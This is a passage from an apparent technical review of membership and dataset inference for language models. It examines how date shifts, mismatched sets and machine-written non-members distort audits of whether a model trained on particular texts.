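A blind classifier can detect a difference between the two sets that does not affect membership scores. To test whether the scores change, Duan and colleagues used the same Pythia models and took members from the Pile's Wikipedia pages, which date from before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with pages created from August 2023 onwards. For the largest model, the AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference-model score and from 0.516 to 0.680 for the plain loss. The models had not memorised anything more, so the increase must have come from the change of non-members.

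They repeated the experiment on arXiv papers, and the AUC generally rose as the non-members got newer. They suggest that new terms and ideas make later text less like the training data. On average, the new Wikipedia pages shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with more than 30% for non-members from the original period. Das and colleagues later got an AUC of 0.799 on the shifted Wikipedia set without using the language model, about the same as the best attack.

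In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 membership scores by deliberately choosing members that did not match the non-members. None of the scores was robust to this mismatch, and some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

Changing WikiMIA's dates does not fix the problem. On WikiMIA-24, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.999 for a simple blind classifier and 0.998 for the best published attack. Despite these findings, researchers still report results on WikiMIA and its successors. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the problem but uses both benchmarks because few others work for OpenAI's closed models.

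A more recent method, described in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026), reached AUCs of 0.953 to 0.983 on WikiMIA across five models. It did much better than the nine other scores in the paper's main comparison, which did not include a blind classifier. The method learns from labelled texts which patterns in a model's token probabilities distinguish members, so it can learn patterns that go with a text's date as well as those that go with memorisation. Since Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of about 0.99 on WikiMIA by counting words, the high AUCs are not good evidence that the method detects training.

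### Narrow windows around the cutoff

An auditor can reduce the effect of age by comparing texts published just before the cutoff with texts published just after it. Economists use the same idea, called regression discontinuity, when they compare families just below and just above the income limit for a benefit.

Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from just before and just after the training cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data is public. They used papers from February 2023, the last month before the cutoff, as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. The AUC of their word-count classifier fell to 0.534, from 0.69 when the members came from all earlier years. The membership tests also dropped to nearly chance.

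Members and non-members both have to come from a narrow range of dates. In the older version of the dataset, only the non-members came from a single month. Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This rule identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives, whereas the best attack had identified 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Even a one-month gap makes some difference. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference with an 8 March deadline. Words that pointed to February were harder to find, but Das and colleagues still reached a true positive rate of 2.7% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. Both results are close to the 1% expected from guessing,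 so the remaining difference between the sets is small and the attack provides little evidence of membership.

Narrow windows are practical only for sources that publish a lot. ArXiv received more than 10,000 papers a month at the time, but an auditor interested in crime novels would find few from any one month. The result also applies only to papers from around the cutoff, and a model may have memorised older papers better because more copies of them were online.

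The method also requires an accurate cutoff date, which is why *Nob-MIAs* (Eichler, Champeil and colleagues, 2024) calls it impractical. If a developer gives February 2023 as its cutoff but downloaded its copy of arXiv in November 2022, the papers from both February and March are non-members. The auditor could easily mistake the resulting AUC of 0.5 for evidence that the developer had not used arXiv at all.

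### Two versions of the same page

Hallinan and colleagues tried to remove differences in topic by using the same Wikipedia pages for both sets. They chose pages whose summary had changed between the end of 2016 and 2024 or later, and used the old summary as the member and the new one as the non-member. They required a minimum number of edits so that the two versions differed meaningfully, and kept the lengths of the two versions within 20% of each other.

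They gave each model the first half of a summary, sampled 50 continuations and measured how much of the real second half the continuations reproduced. For GPT-4o, this gave an AUC of 0.83 on WikiMIA-24 but only 0.55 on the paired summaries. Most of the apparent success on WikiMIA-24 therefore probably came from the difference in topics and dates.

Pairing greatly reduced the difference between the sets but did not eliminate it. Emelyanov and colleagues got a blind AUC of 0.577 on the paired summaries, slightly higher than the attack's AUC on GPT-4o. The attack's best AUC in the original experiments was 0.64, for some of the older models. That is higher than the blind classifier's AUC, so it may reflect some real membership signal, although a better blind classifier might match it.

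The pairs also make it less certain that the non-members were absent from the training data. An editor who updates a summary usually keeps some of the old sentences, so a model trained on the 2016 version has also trained on parts of the new one. This pushes the scores of the two versions closer together and can hide real memorisation. Requiring more edits would reduce the overlap but also make the two versions less alike.

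### Filtering the sets until they look alike

Eichler and colleagues left the dates as they were and searched for members and non-members that resembled each other. They chose from 7,300 likely members and 2,400 non-members, all Project Gutenberg books from 1850 to 1910 with the library's added text removed. A word-count classifier separated random samples of the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

They first matched the sets on one property, the share of each book's seven-character sequences that also occurred in other members. They added non-members one at a time, always choosing the book that brought the two distributions closest together. The distributions ended up almost identical, but the blind AUC fell only to 0.82 because the sets still differed in other ways.

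Their other method used the blind classifier. They trained it on some of the books, applied it to the rest, and kept the books with the least certain predictions, where the predicted probability of membership was close to 0.5. A new classifier trained on the selected books had an AUC of only 0.58. On OpenLLaMA, the AUC of the best membership test, which combined many scores, also fell from 0.740 to 0.634.

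The remaining 0.634 is more credible than the original 0.740, but it describes an unusual group of books. The filter discards any book that is typical of its set, so the result may not apply to the books a rights holder wants to test. The filter also removes only differences that its classifier can detect. Auditors can instead keep all the texts and give more weight to those that resemble the other set. This requires an estimate of each text's probability of being a member, known as its propensity score, and that estimate has the same limitation as the classifier.

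### What a blind AUC near 0.5 leaves open

Researchers now routinely check new benchmarks with blind classifiers. Shi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.50 for *OLMo-Detect*, and *CheckMIABench* (2026) also reports no blind signal on its cleaned division of the Pile. These are good results, but Meeus and colleagues warn that a blind classifier gives only a lower bound on the difference. For example, a classifier that only counts words cannot detect that one set has more complex sentences if both sets use the same words.

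The blind classifier may also be too imprecise to reliably detect a difference between the texts as large as the entire membership signal. On the Wikipedia passages in MIMIR, Meeus and colleagues measured a blind AUC of 0.516, with a standard deviation of 0.040 between runs. The plain loss of a Pythia model had an AUC of 0.515 on the same type of passage. An undetected difference matters most for dataset inference, because pooling does not remove it.

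A few texts can also be easy to identify even when the AUC is near 0.5. Das and colleagues found this in LAION-MI, a dataset of images with captions. Its makers had translated the non-members' captions into English and then selected images for which a classifier could not tell the two sets apart on average. But a few members' captions contained Russian letters or special spacing characters, which the translation program rarely or never produced. By looking for short sequences of characters like these, they reached a TPR of 8.9% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. On a balanced set, about 90% of the texts flagged this way would be members.

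The filtered Gutenberg books had the same weakness. Filtering lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.84 to 0.58, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 3% to 6%. An auditor who plans to accuse a developer on the basis of a strict threshold should therefore test the blind classifier at that threshold as well as reporting its AUC.

### Running the test on a second model

An auditor can also run the same membership test on a comparison model, ideally one trained on neither set. If the test separates the sets there too, the cause must lie in the texts. This check can reveal differences that affect language models but don't show up in word counts.

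In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used a version of this check to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books. They had legal access to 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. They split the books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words.

The researchers tested the models with a multiple-choice quiz called DE-COP. For each passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases, and the audited model had to pick the original from the four options. A model should recognise the exact wording more often if it trained on the book. Models also tend to choose certain positions more often, such as option A, so the researchers repeated each question with the options in all 24 orders. The share of correct answers is the passage's guess rate.

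GPT-4o picked the original text over paraphrases 78% of the time even for books published after its cutoff, because it is good at telling human writing from paraphrases. Random guessing would give 25%. A high rate of correct guesses alone is therefore not evidence of training, so the researchers averaged the rates for each book and compared books from before the cutoff with books from after it.

On the paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The interval is wide because the comparison involved only 24 books, 19 from before the cutoff and 5 from after. GPT-4o had a higher guess rate on the older book in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book.

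This could still be an effect of the books' age. The quiz reduces this risk somewhat, because all four options give the same facts, names and dates. But if people had used AI to help write the newer books, for example, their text would be harder to tell from a paraphrase, and the guess rate would fall even if the model had trained on none of the books.

The researchers used GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same October 2023 cutoff, as a control. If age alone made the older books easier to recognise, Mini might show the same pattern, but its AUC was only 0.56. This is some evidence against age as the explanation, but the control is only partial. Mini is worse at the quiz in general and may miss differences in style that GPT-4o detects. It may also have trained on the same books and memorised less of them. The confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.28 to 0.83, which includes GPT-4o's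 result. A better control would be a model as capable as GPT-4o that was known not to have trained on any of the books, but outsiders are unlikely to find one.

Rosenblat and colleagues also repeated the analysis with false cutoff dates. If style had been changing gradually, dividing the books at an earlier date should have produced a similar separation. For individual passages, the earlier dates gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 at the real cutoff. Some later dates gave higher AUCs than the real one, so the researchers looked more closely at the five books they had treated as unseen. O'Reilly had released draft chapters of two of them before the cutoff, so only three were certainly new. If GPT-4o trained on the draft chapters, the real separation is larger than the study found.

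The researchers call their findings preliminary. They also disclose that one of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, runs the company that published the books, and that the O'Reilly Foundation provided part of the funding. The study provides some evidence that GPT-4o trained on some of the paywalled text, but doesn't prove it, because there were so few unseen books and no fully suitable comparison model.

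## Does user-written or unpublished text make better non-members?

Text from after a training cutoff always differs from the members in age. To avoid this, an auditor can look for text of any date that the developer is unlikely to have collected. Posts on public websites resemble ordinary training data, but the developer may well have collected them too. Private text that nobody has put online and text that researchers pay people to write are more likely to be absent from the training data, but both often differ from the published works that a rights holder would want to test.

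### Public posts

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, built StackMIA from the 20 largest question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. They treated a question as a member if it and its answers all dated from before 2017, and as a non-member if it dated from 2023 or later. They kept only the questions, because developers may order the answers differently, and dropped any that contained formulas or code.

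StackMIA includes about 2,000 posts for each recent month, so an auditor can pick months after a newer model's cutoff. But researchers keep using the original experiments' fixed subset, whose non-members start in May 2023. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, which appeared in September 2026, tests on that subset.

StackMIA uses user-written text but still splits members from non-members by the training cutoff. The age gap does less harm than in WikiMIA, probably because questions about English grammar change more slowly than the news. Ye and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.621 for their own membership test across eight models, and 0.587 for the plain loss. Meeus and colleagues found an AUC of 0.61 for Stack Exchange posts using word counts, which is high enough to account for those results.

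User posts work much better when their dates do not separate the suspect and held-out sets. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran dataset inference on four sizes of Pythia, using posts from Stack Exchange and the technology forum Hacker News in the Pile's own training and test data. The method was correct in all 16 tests, half of which used posts that the models had not trained on. Elsewhere in the study, it gave false positives when the suspect and held-out sets came from different distributions. The good results therefore depended on a matching test set, which an auditor of a commercial model rarely has.

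OLMo 2's developers kept Stack Exchange material for training only if the question had at least three votes and the answer at least five. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below this threshold and members from just above it, and matched the two sets on dates and vocabulary. A word-count classifier could not tell the sets apart (AUC 0.48).

They also used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, choosing ones that OLMo 2's developers had left out of its training data. They could be confident that the text from both sources was non-member text only because that training data is public. WildChat would be a poor choice for auditing OpenAI's models, because the conversations passed through OpenAI's systems before publication and ChatGPT wrote one side of each.

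### Commissioned text

An auditor can also pay people to write something new and then keep it offline. Gaines and Vertanen (2025) did this in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* to compare how well models predict the messages of people who cannot speak and who type with aids such as eye trackers. Real messages are hard to obtain for practical, ethical and privacy reasons, and the existing substitutes were online, so the models might have trained on them.

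They put together two private collections totaling about 40,000 words. For the first, they reused messages that 227 crowdworkers had invented for a 2014 study, almost none of which had ever been public. For the second, they paid workers $0.80 each to write eight things they might say in an everyday situation, such as talking about the weather. They rejected 54 workers, mostly for poor English or for misunderstanding the task, and kept the sentences of 246. They also removed the sentences they printed as examples in their paper.

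This is good evidence that the models had not trained on the messages, although a phrase as ordinary as "I lost the book" must appear in many other texts. The messages would be little use for testing whether a model had trained on a newspaper, because their sentences average only seven or eight words. The messages even differed from the text of a real user of such a device, whose sentences were more than twice as long. That user's text came from prepared presentations, while the workers had imagined casual conversations.

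Gaines and Vertanen also tested the models on COMM2, a public collection of messages from 2013 that people wrote in response to similar prompts. This allows a rough comparison between text that a model could have trained on and text that it could not. For OPT-350m, an open model from Meta, the perplexity per character was 2.20 on COMM2 and 2.15 on the private conversational messages, so the model predicted the public messages no better than the private ones. OPT-350m may still have trained on COMM2, because a small difference between the two collections could hide the effect of training.

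Hiring better writers does not guarantee that their text will match published text either. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared short stories from the *New Yorker* with stories that skilled writers had produced in workshops. At each point in a story, Sui had a model write the next sentence, then compared the model's loss on that sentence with its loss on the author's. The author's sentence typically had two to four times the loss, and the gap was wider for the *New Yorker* stories, which Sui suggests is because they had been edited more.

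Sui's measure depends partly on the sentences that the model writes, so it does not directly compare the losses of the two collections. But it suggests that workshop stories may be easier to predict than published fiction. If so, an auditor who used workshop stories as non-members would set too strict a threshold and miss some members.

Workers commissioned to write text can also now ask a chatbot to write it for them. The messages from 2014 avoid this problem because they predate these chatbots. For newer text, a review like the one by Gaines and Vertanen would not be enough, because a chatbot's answer is usually in good English and follows the instructions. Machine-written answers would also tend to be easy for the audited model to predict, which again makes the threshold too strict. Supervised writing sessions would reduce the risk, but they cost more than $0.80 per person.

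### An author's unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished text that the rights holder already has. For example, an author may have written several drafts of a chapter and published only one. A model trained on the book should respond differently to the published version than to the other drafts.

In their proposal, the author takes the published text and the drafts to an arbiter, a trusted third party who has access to the model's loss. The arbiter first checks that the two sets are comparable and that the drafts have stayed private. The arbiter then runs dataset inference, for which Maini and colleagues used 52 membership scores. They repeated the test with ten random ways of dividing each set into halves and combined the p-values as

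p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

This is a cautious way to combine p-values. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.096, just below the 0.1 threshold they used.

On the Pile, the p-values were often below 10⁻³⁰, and about 100 passages were enough for the test to work on more than half of its 20 parts. The signal was clearer for larger models and for models trained on data that still contained duplicates.

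However, Maini and colleagues tested the method on random splits of the Pile, not on drafts. Drafts pose the same dilemma as two versions of a Wikipedia page. A late draft may share so many sentences with the printed chapter that the test misses real training, while an early draft is less like the finished text. The author could offer separate unpublished pieces instead, but these usually went unpublished for a reason, such as being unfinished or rejected by an editor, so they may differ from the published work.

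Private text, such as internal documents and personal messages, makes reasonable non-members only if the suspect set consists of similar documents, such as files leaked from the same company. Even then, whoever leaked the files probably did not choose them at random. Private text can also become public later. For example, the Pile includes e-mails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator released during an investigation.

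### One blogger's posts

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested dataset inference on what should be the easiest case for an author. They collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger on related topics, all dating from after the Pile's release, and shuffled them. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of the posts for one pass and divided the rest into a suspect set and a held-out set. The model had trained on neither set, so dataset inference should have found no difference between them.

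They ran the test with different numbers of passages per post. They also trained a small transformer to separate the two sets by their text alone.

| Passages per post | AUC of the text classifier | p-value of dataset inference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.552 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.532 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.582 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.586 | below 0.001 |

All of these results are false positives. With five passages per post, the classifier's AUC was only 0.52, so even a careful arbiter would probably have accepted the two sets as comparable.

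Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so the two sets contain different words. They conclude that authors need another source of held-out text, and propose having a language model write it. But they had shuffled the posts, so the two sets could differ only by chance. A t-test accounts for chance differences, provided that the passages are independent.

Passages from the same post are not independent. If one post is about an obscure camera, all 25 of its passages may be hard to predict, and they all end up in the same set. Suppose that 10% of the variation in scores comes from differences between posts. With m passages per post, the variance of a set's average score is then larger than the t-test assumes by a factor of

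1 + (m − 1) × 0.1.

For 25 passages per post, the factor is 3.4. A set of 1,000 passages from 40 posts therefore carries as much information as about 294 independent passages, and a test designed to have a false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 19%.

Dataset inference makes this worse if passages from one post end up in both halves of the data. The linear model learns from the first half which scores happen to differ between the two groups of posts. The second half contains other passages from the same posts, so the same chance difference appears there and seems to be confirmed. In the example, learning the direction of the difference alone would nearly double the FPR of 19%, and choosing among many scores would raise it further.

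Zhao and colleagues didn't correct for passages coming from the same post, which probably explains part of their result but may not explain all of it. With five passages per post, the factor in the example is only 1.4, which would not normally turn a chance difference into a p-value of 0.002. They also studied only one blogger, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would fail for other authors.

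An auditor can avoid the problem by treating each post as one unit. This means keeping all of a post's passages in the same half and then running a permutation test:

1. Run the whole analysis and record the difference between the suspect set and the held-out set.
2. Reassign whole posts to the two sets at random and run the analysis again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of runs in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.

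If the posts were assigned to the two sets at random, this test keeps to its stated FPR. But the auditor has much less evidence, because an author with 30 essays has only 30 units, however many passages the essays contain. Authors also do not choose at random what to publish, so their published and unpublished work may differ systematically, and the test cannot correct for this.

### How publication changes the comparison

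The first of Zhang and colleagues' two objections to using drafts is that a finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality, completeness and structure. The finished version may be more predictable to a model even if the model never trained on it. Differences in style may also cause errors in methods that do not use the model's loss. The method in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) needs only a model's output. Its highest false-positive rate was on Gutenberg books, possibly because it treated their style as a sign of training.

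The second objection would apply even if the drafts were a perfect match. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may train on their writing. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary history of *Harry Potter*. In it, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, so the first book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne, a name about as common in the UK. A developer removes every excerpt of the book from its model's training data. An auditor then compares the model's loss on the published book with its loss on a copy in which the hero is called Leo Osborne.

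Even if the model hasn't trained on the book, it will very probably have a lower loss on the *Harry Potter* version, because it has trained on encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter and on nothing comparable about Leo Osborne. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the book, even though the choice of name was random. To measure the false positive rate properly, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the whole web and train the model again.

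This is a serious problem for famous books but matters much less for a blog post that few people have read or quoted. An auditor can also search the web for quotations and summaries of the published text and leave out the passages they cover, although the search will miss some.

The example also exaggerates the problem for ordinary drafts, because most drafts of a *Harry Potter* chapter would already have had a hero called Harry Potter. Learning from fan pages would make both versions easier for the model to predict, so much of the effect would cancel out. The published version would be easier to predict than the draft only where it contained something the draft lacked, such as a scene that reviewers described.

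How much the objection matters also depends on what the author wants to prove. Long quotations on other websites support the claim that the model trained on the author's words from any source, but not the narrower claim that the developer used a copy of the book itself. Reviews and plot summaries support neither claim. To avoid the problem, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a random string to the text before publication, since nobody is likely to quote or discuss the string.

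### Keeping the held-out text private

A private text is a good non-member only while it stays private, and an audit can expose it. To get scores from a model that runs on a company's servers, the auditor has to send the company the held-out text. The current test is unaffected because the model has already been trained. But if the company's terms allow it to train on what users submit, its next model may be trained on the text. An auditor who reused the set to test that model would then be comparing members with members, and could miss that the model was trained on the text under investigation.

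Gaines and Vertanen ran all their models on their own hardware. They intend to share their messages only with researchers who agree not to leak them online or to hosted models. This protects the messages, but it prevents anyone from using them to audit a model available only as an online service. An auditor could instead get the provider to promise in writing not to keep the text, or could use each part of the held-out set only once.

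Drafts may also have reached a chatbot's developer before the audit, for example if the author asked the chatbot to correct a chapter. The arbiter should therefore ask which online tools the author used and exclude any draft that went through a tool from the company under suspicion.

The author also has an interest in the result. Zhao and colleagues warn that a dishonest author could supply held-out text that differs from the published work, such as rough notes instead of finished chapters, to produce a false positive. A blind classifier would probably detect rough notes, but it might miss a subtler difference. It would be safer for the author to hand over all their unpublished text and let the arbiter choose what to use. The developer will also want to inspect the held-out set, but the author needs to keep it from the developer.

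Collecting user-written text may also compromise other people's privacy. A person who donates a message thread can consent to the use of their own messages, but the thread also contains messages from people who have not consented. People who post on a public forum have not necessarily agreed to appear in a permanent research dataset either. Consent is easier to get for commissioned text. Gaines and Vertanen's paid workers signed a consent form, and the instructions told them not to enter full names or other private details.

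Gaines and Vertanen also removed sentences that might identify someone. This is good practice, but it can affect the scores in an audit, because names are often among the least predictable words in a text and Min-K% uses only the least predictable tokens. If an auditor removes names from the non-members but not from the suspect texts, the non-members will look more like members than they should. The auditor should therefore treat both sets the same way, even though the names in the suspect texts may be some of the best evidence that the model memorised them.

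## Can a language model write the non-members?

An auditor who cannot find suitable non-members can have a language model write them. A passage generated today cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year. The generator can imitate a patent, a forum post or a particular novelist. It can also produce a new set for every audit, so the auditor does not have to keep a collection secret.

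Text newly generated by a language model is almost certainly absent from the audited model's training data. The main exception is a passage that the generator memorised in training and reproduces, because the audited model may have trained on the same passage. An auditor can search the web for long matches and discard the generated passages that contain them.

Making the generated text resemble the suspect text is harder, because language models generate text that is easy for language models to predict. Membership scores rate easily predicted text as likely training data.

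### Why membership scores respond to machine-written text

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes for all possible next tokens. Improbable tokens therefore come up rarely, and common generation settings exclude the least probable ones. People often have reasons to write something improbable, such as an odd name or an unexpected turn in a story. In Sui's comparison of short stories, the human-written sentences were much harder to predict than the model's.

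Training also lowers the loss on members, so a low loss alone doesn't show whether a passage was memorised or generated. Min-K% has the same problem, because generated text contains few highly unlikely tokens.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, give a theoretical reason for the overlap. To detect machine-written text, one has to decide whether a text came from human writing in general or from the model. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best test at any fixed false-positive rate compares the text's probability under the two explanations. In membership inference, the second explanation is that the text came from the training data. A model with unlimited capacity and data would reproduce the distribution of its training data, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for that explanation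 too. Both tasks then require the same comparison:

log P(text) under the audited model, against log P(text) under human writing in general.

The paper uses the ratio of the two logarithms, while the lemma uses their difference, but the reasoning is the same. Nobody knows the second quantity, but many membership scores can be seen as rough substitutes for it, including a reference model and the compressed size. As Koike and colleagues acknowledge, the argument is idealised because real models usually train on their data only once.

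Experiments that Koike and colleagues reported at the ICML conference in 2026 support the connection between detecting members and detecting machine-written text. They ranked 15 methods by how well each separated members from non-members in MIMIR, and again by how well each separated human-written from machine-written text in a different collection. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars, a method designed to detect machine-written text, performed best on both tasks.

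Min-K% can detect machine-written text even when the audited model did not generate it. Koike and colleagues scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 with two small open models, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not provide the probabilities these methods need. Min-K% detected this text about as well as strong purpose-built detectors, or better.

### Replacing human non-members with generated ones

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured how synthetic non-members affect membership tests. They audited GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile, using members and non-members from the Wikipedia and arXiv parts of MIMIR. They then gave a generator the first 30 tokens of each non-member, had it continue the text to at most 200 tokens, and used the results in place of the human-written non-members. They kept the members and the audited model the same.

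These are the AUCs on Wikipedia:

| Author of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference model | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

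When Llama 3.1 wrote the non-members, the loss did much worse than guessing, because the generated passage had a lower loss than the member 80% of the time. Min-K%++ almost always gave GPT-Neo's own text a more member-like score than the text GPT-Neo had trained on.

The results with human non-members are probably somewhat too high because Naseh and Mireshghallah chose data with limited overlap between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues found that filtering for low overlap can itself make the two sets differ. But a baseline closer to 0.5 would not change the main finding, since most of the scores fell far below 0.5.

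The effect was less uniform on arXiv papers. The AUC of the loss fell from 0.79 to 0.32 with text by Llama 3.1, but only to 0.61 with text by GPT-3.5. The AUC of the reference-model score rose from 0.72 to about 0.9 with text by either model. An auditor therefore cannot assume that machine-written text always looks like training data, or correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

If the auditor uses the loss with a fixed threshold, the error usually favours the developer. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, an AUC of 0.20 means that the machine-written passages have an average loss about 0.6 below that of the members. If the members average 3.0, the machine-written passages average 2.4, and the threshold that flags 1% of them as members is 1.24. Only about one member in 4,600 has a loss that low, so the test would miss nearly all the members.

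Dataset inference can fail in the opposite direction. If the held-out set is machine-written, the suspect texts can have higher losses because people wrote them, and the linear model can learn this difference. The t-test then finds a highly significant difference even if the audited model trained on neither set.

How the generator is used also matters. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase members from Wikipedia, arXiv and the forum Hacker News in a different style. At strict thresholds, the membership tests tended to classify these paraphrases as non-members. A paraphrase has to keep the facts of the original, so the generator has less freedom to produce predictable text than when it continues a passage. Rewording also removes any exact phrases that the audited model had memorised, and those phrases may explain why a member has an extremely low loss.

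The ReCaLL method places other passages in front of the suspect text and measures how much they change the model's loss on that text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes how GPT-4o can write these passages to match the suspect text's length, subject and style if the auditor has no reliable non-members. ReCaLL does not score the passages themselves, so their own low loss does not enter the score directly. But like any membership score, it still needs a comparison set.

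### The zlib exception

Zlib was the only score whose AUC stayed above 0.5 with every generator on both sources. It reached 0.958 on Wikipedia and 0.996 on arXiv, both with text by Llama 2. Naseh and Mireshghallah take this as a sign that zlib is more robust to machine-written text, but say the reason needs further study.

The zlib AUC rose on both sources when text from any of the five generators replaced the human non-members. On arXiv, it rose from 0.784 with human non-members to between 0.909 and 0.996 with generated ones. A robust score would have given about the same AUC with either kind. Only the non-members had changed, so the generated text must have caused the increase. The zlib score also appears to respond to machine-written text, but it shifts that text toward non-membership.

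This could happen because a smaller compressed size raises the zlib score. Koike and colleagues found that machine-written text compressed to a smaller size than human text, whereas members and non-members in MIMIR compressed about equally well. Suppose a human-written passage has a loss of 3.0 and compresses to 500 bytes, for a score of 0.0060. A machine-written passage with a loss of 2.4 gets the same score if it compresses to 400 bytes. If it compresses to 320 bytes, its score is 0.0075, so it looks less like a member than the human passage despite its lower loss.

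In the data that Koike and colleagues used, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and zlib ranked 14th of the 15 methods at detecting machine-written text. Something must have made the compressed size matter more in the GPT-Neo experiment, possibly the length of the passages. The loss is an average per token, but the compressed size covers the whole passage, so shorter passages get higher zlib scores. Some generators may have stopped well before 200 tokens. Shorter passages also tend to have a higher average loss, because the first few tokens are usually the hardest to predict. This fits the results for Llama 2, whose passages looked the least member-like of all the generated text by both loss and zlib. Naseh and Mireshghallah do not report the lengths or compressed sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

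This error is more dangerous for a developer than the one that affects the loss. Members and human-written non-members had fairly similar zlib scores, but Llama 2's passages scored much higher, so almost any human-written text would look like training data compared with them.

### Choosing a different kind of generator

Researchers who audit image models have the same problem and have tried to solve it by changing the generator. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a picture collection a model trained on. For non-members, it uses a generator to redraw each suspect picture.

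If the generator and the audited model work on the same principle, the redrawn pictures have an unusually low loss under the audited model. Łapacz and colleagues therefore generate the non-members with a different kind of model from the one they audit. To audit an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece much as a language model builds a text, they use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. To audit a diffusion model, they use an autoregressive one. Because the two kinds are trained to minimise different losses, a picture typical of one need not have a low loss under the other.

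They also send the suspect pictures through the generator's autoencoder, the component that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This leaves the same fine traces of machine generation in both sets. On one large model, their estimates of the share were off by 0.058 on average. However, they did not test a collection that was entirely absent from the model's training data, so the results do not show how often the method would lead to a false accusation against a developer.

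Neither step works as well for text. Almost all language models are trained to predict the next token, which is probably why text by GPT-3.5 distorted the scores of GPT-Neo, an unrelated model. Rewording the suspect texts by machine would give both sets the same traces of machine writing, but would also remove the exact wording that the audited model may have memorised.

### Completing the author's own sentences

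After dataset inference had produced false positives on one blogger's posts, Zhao and colleagues wanted generated text that could replace an author's unpublished work. They tried to make it so similar to the suspect text that little difference was left to correct.

They first gave GPT-4 Turbo ten example passages and asked it to paraphrase another. A small transformer trained from scratch could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.990. When they asked GPT-4 to complete an unfinished passage, the AUC was 0.992. Even a classifier based on how often each word appeared did well, partly because GPT-4 used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" much more often than the human writers.

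The next step was preference optimisation, a kind of training that repeatedly favours the human-written passages over the generator's latest attempts. This lowered the word-count AUC to 0.502, but the transformer still reached 0.589. An auditor who checked only word counts would have missed the remaining difference between the synthetic and human-written text.

The method they settled on works like this:

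1. Cut the suspect documents into passages of 32 or 64 tokens, with a limit on how many come from any one document.
2. Shuffle the passages and set 2,000 of them aside.
3. Fine-tune a generator, in this case Meta's Llama 3 8B, on the remaining passages.
4. Divide each of the 2,000 passages in half. Give the generator the first half and have it write a new second half.
5. Use the real second halves as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set.

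For example, one passage from a medical abstract breaks off after mentioning 117 patients. The real ending gives the number who had follow-up scans. The generated ending divides the patients into groups of 76 and 41, then mentions those who needed an operation.

Both endings continue the same opening, so they usually share a topic and style and start at the same point in a sentence. The generator also has little room to drift from the original in a short passage. The transformer's AUC was only 0.522 for these endings, and the word-count classifier performed at chance.

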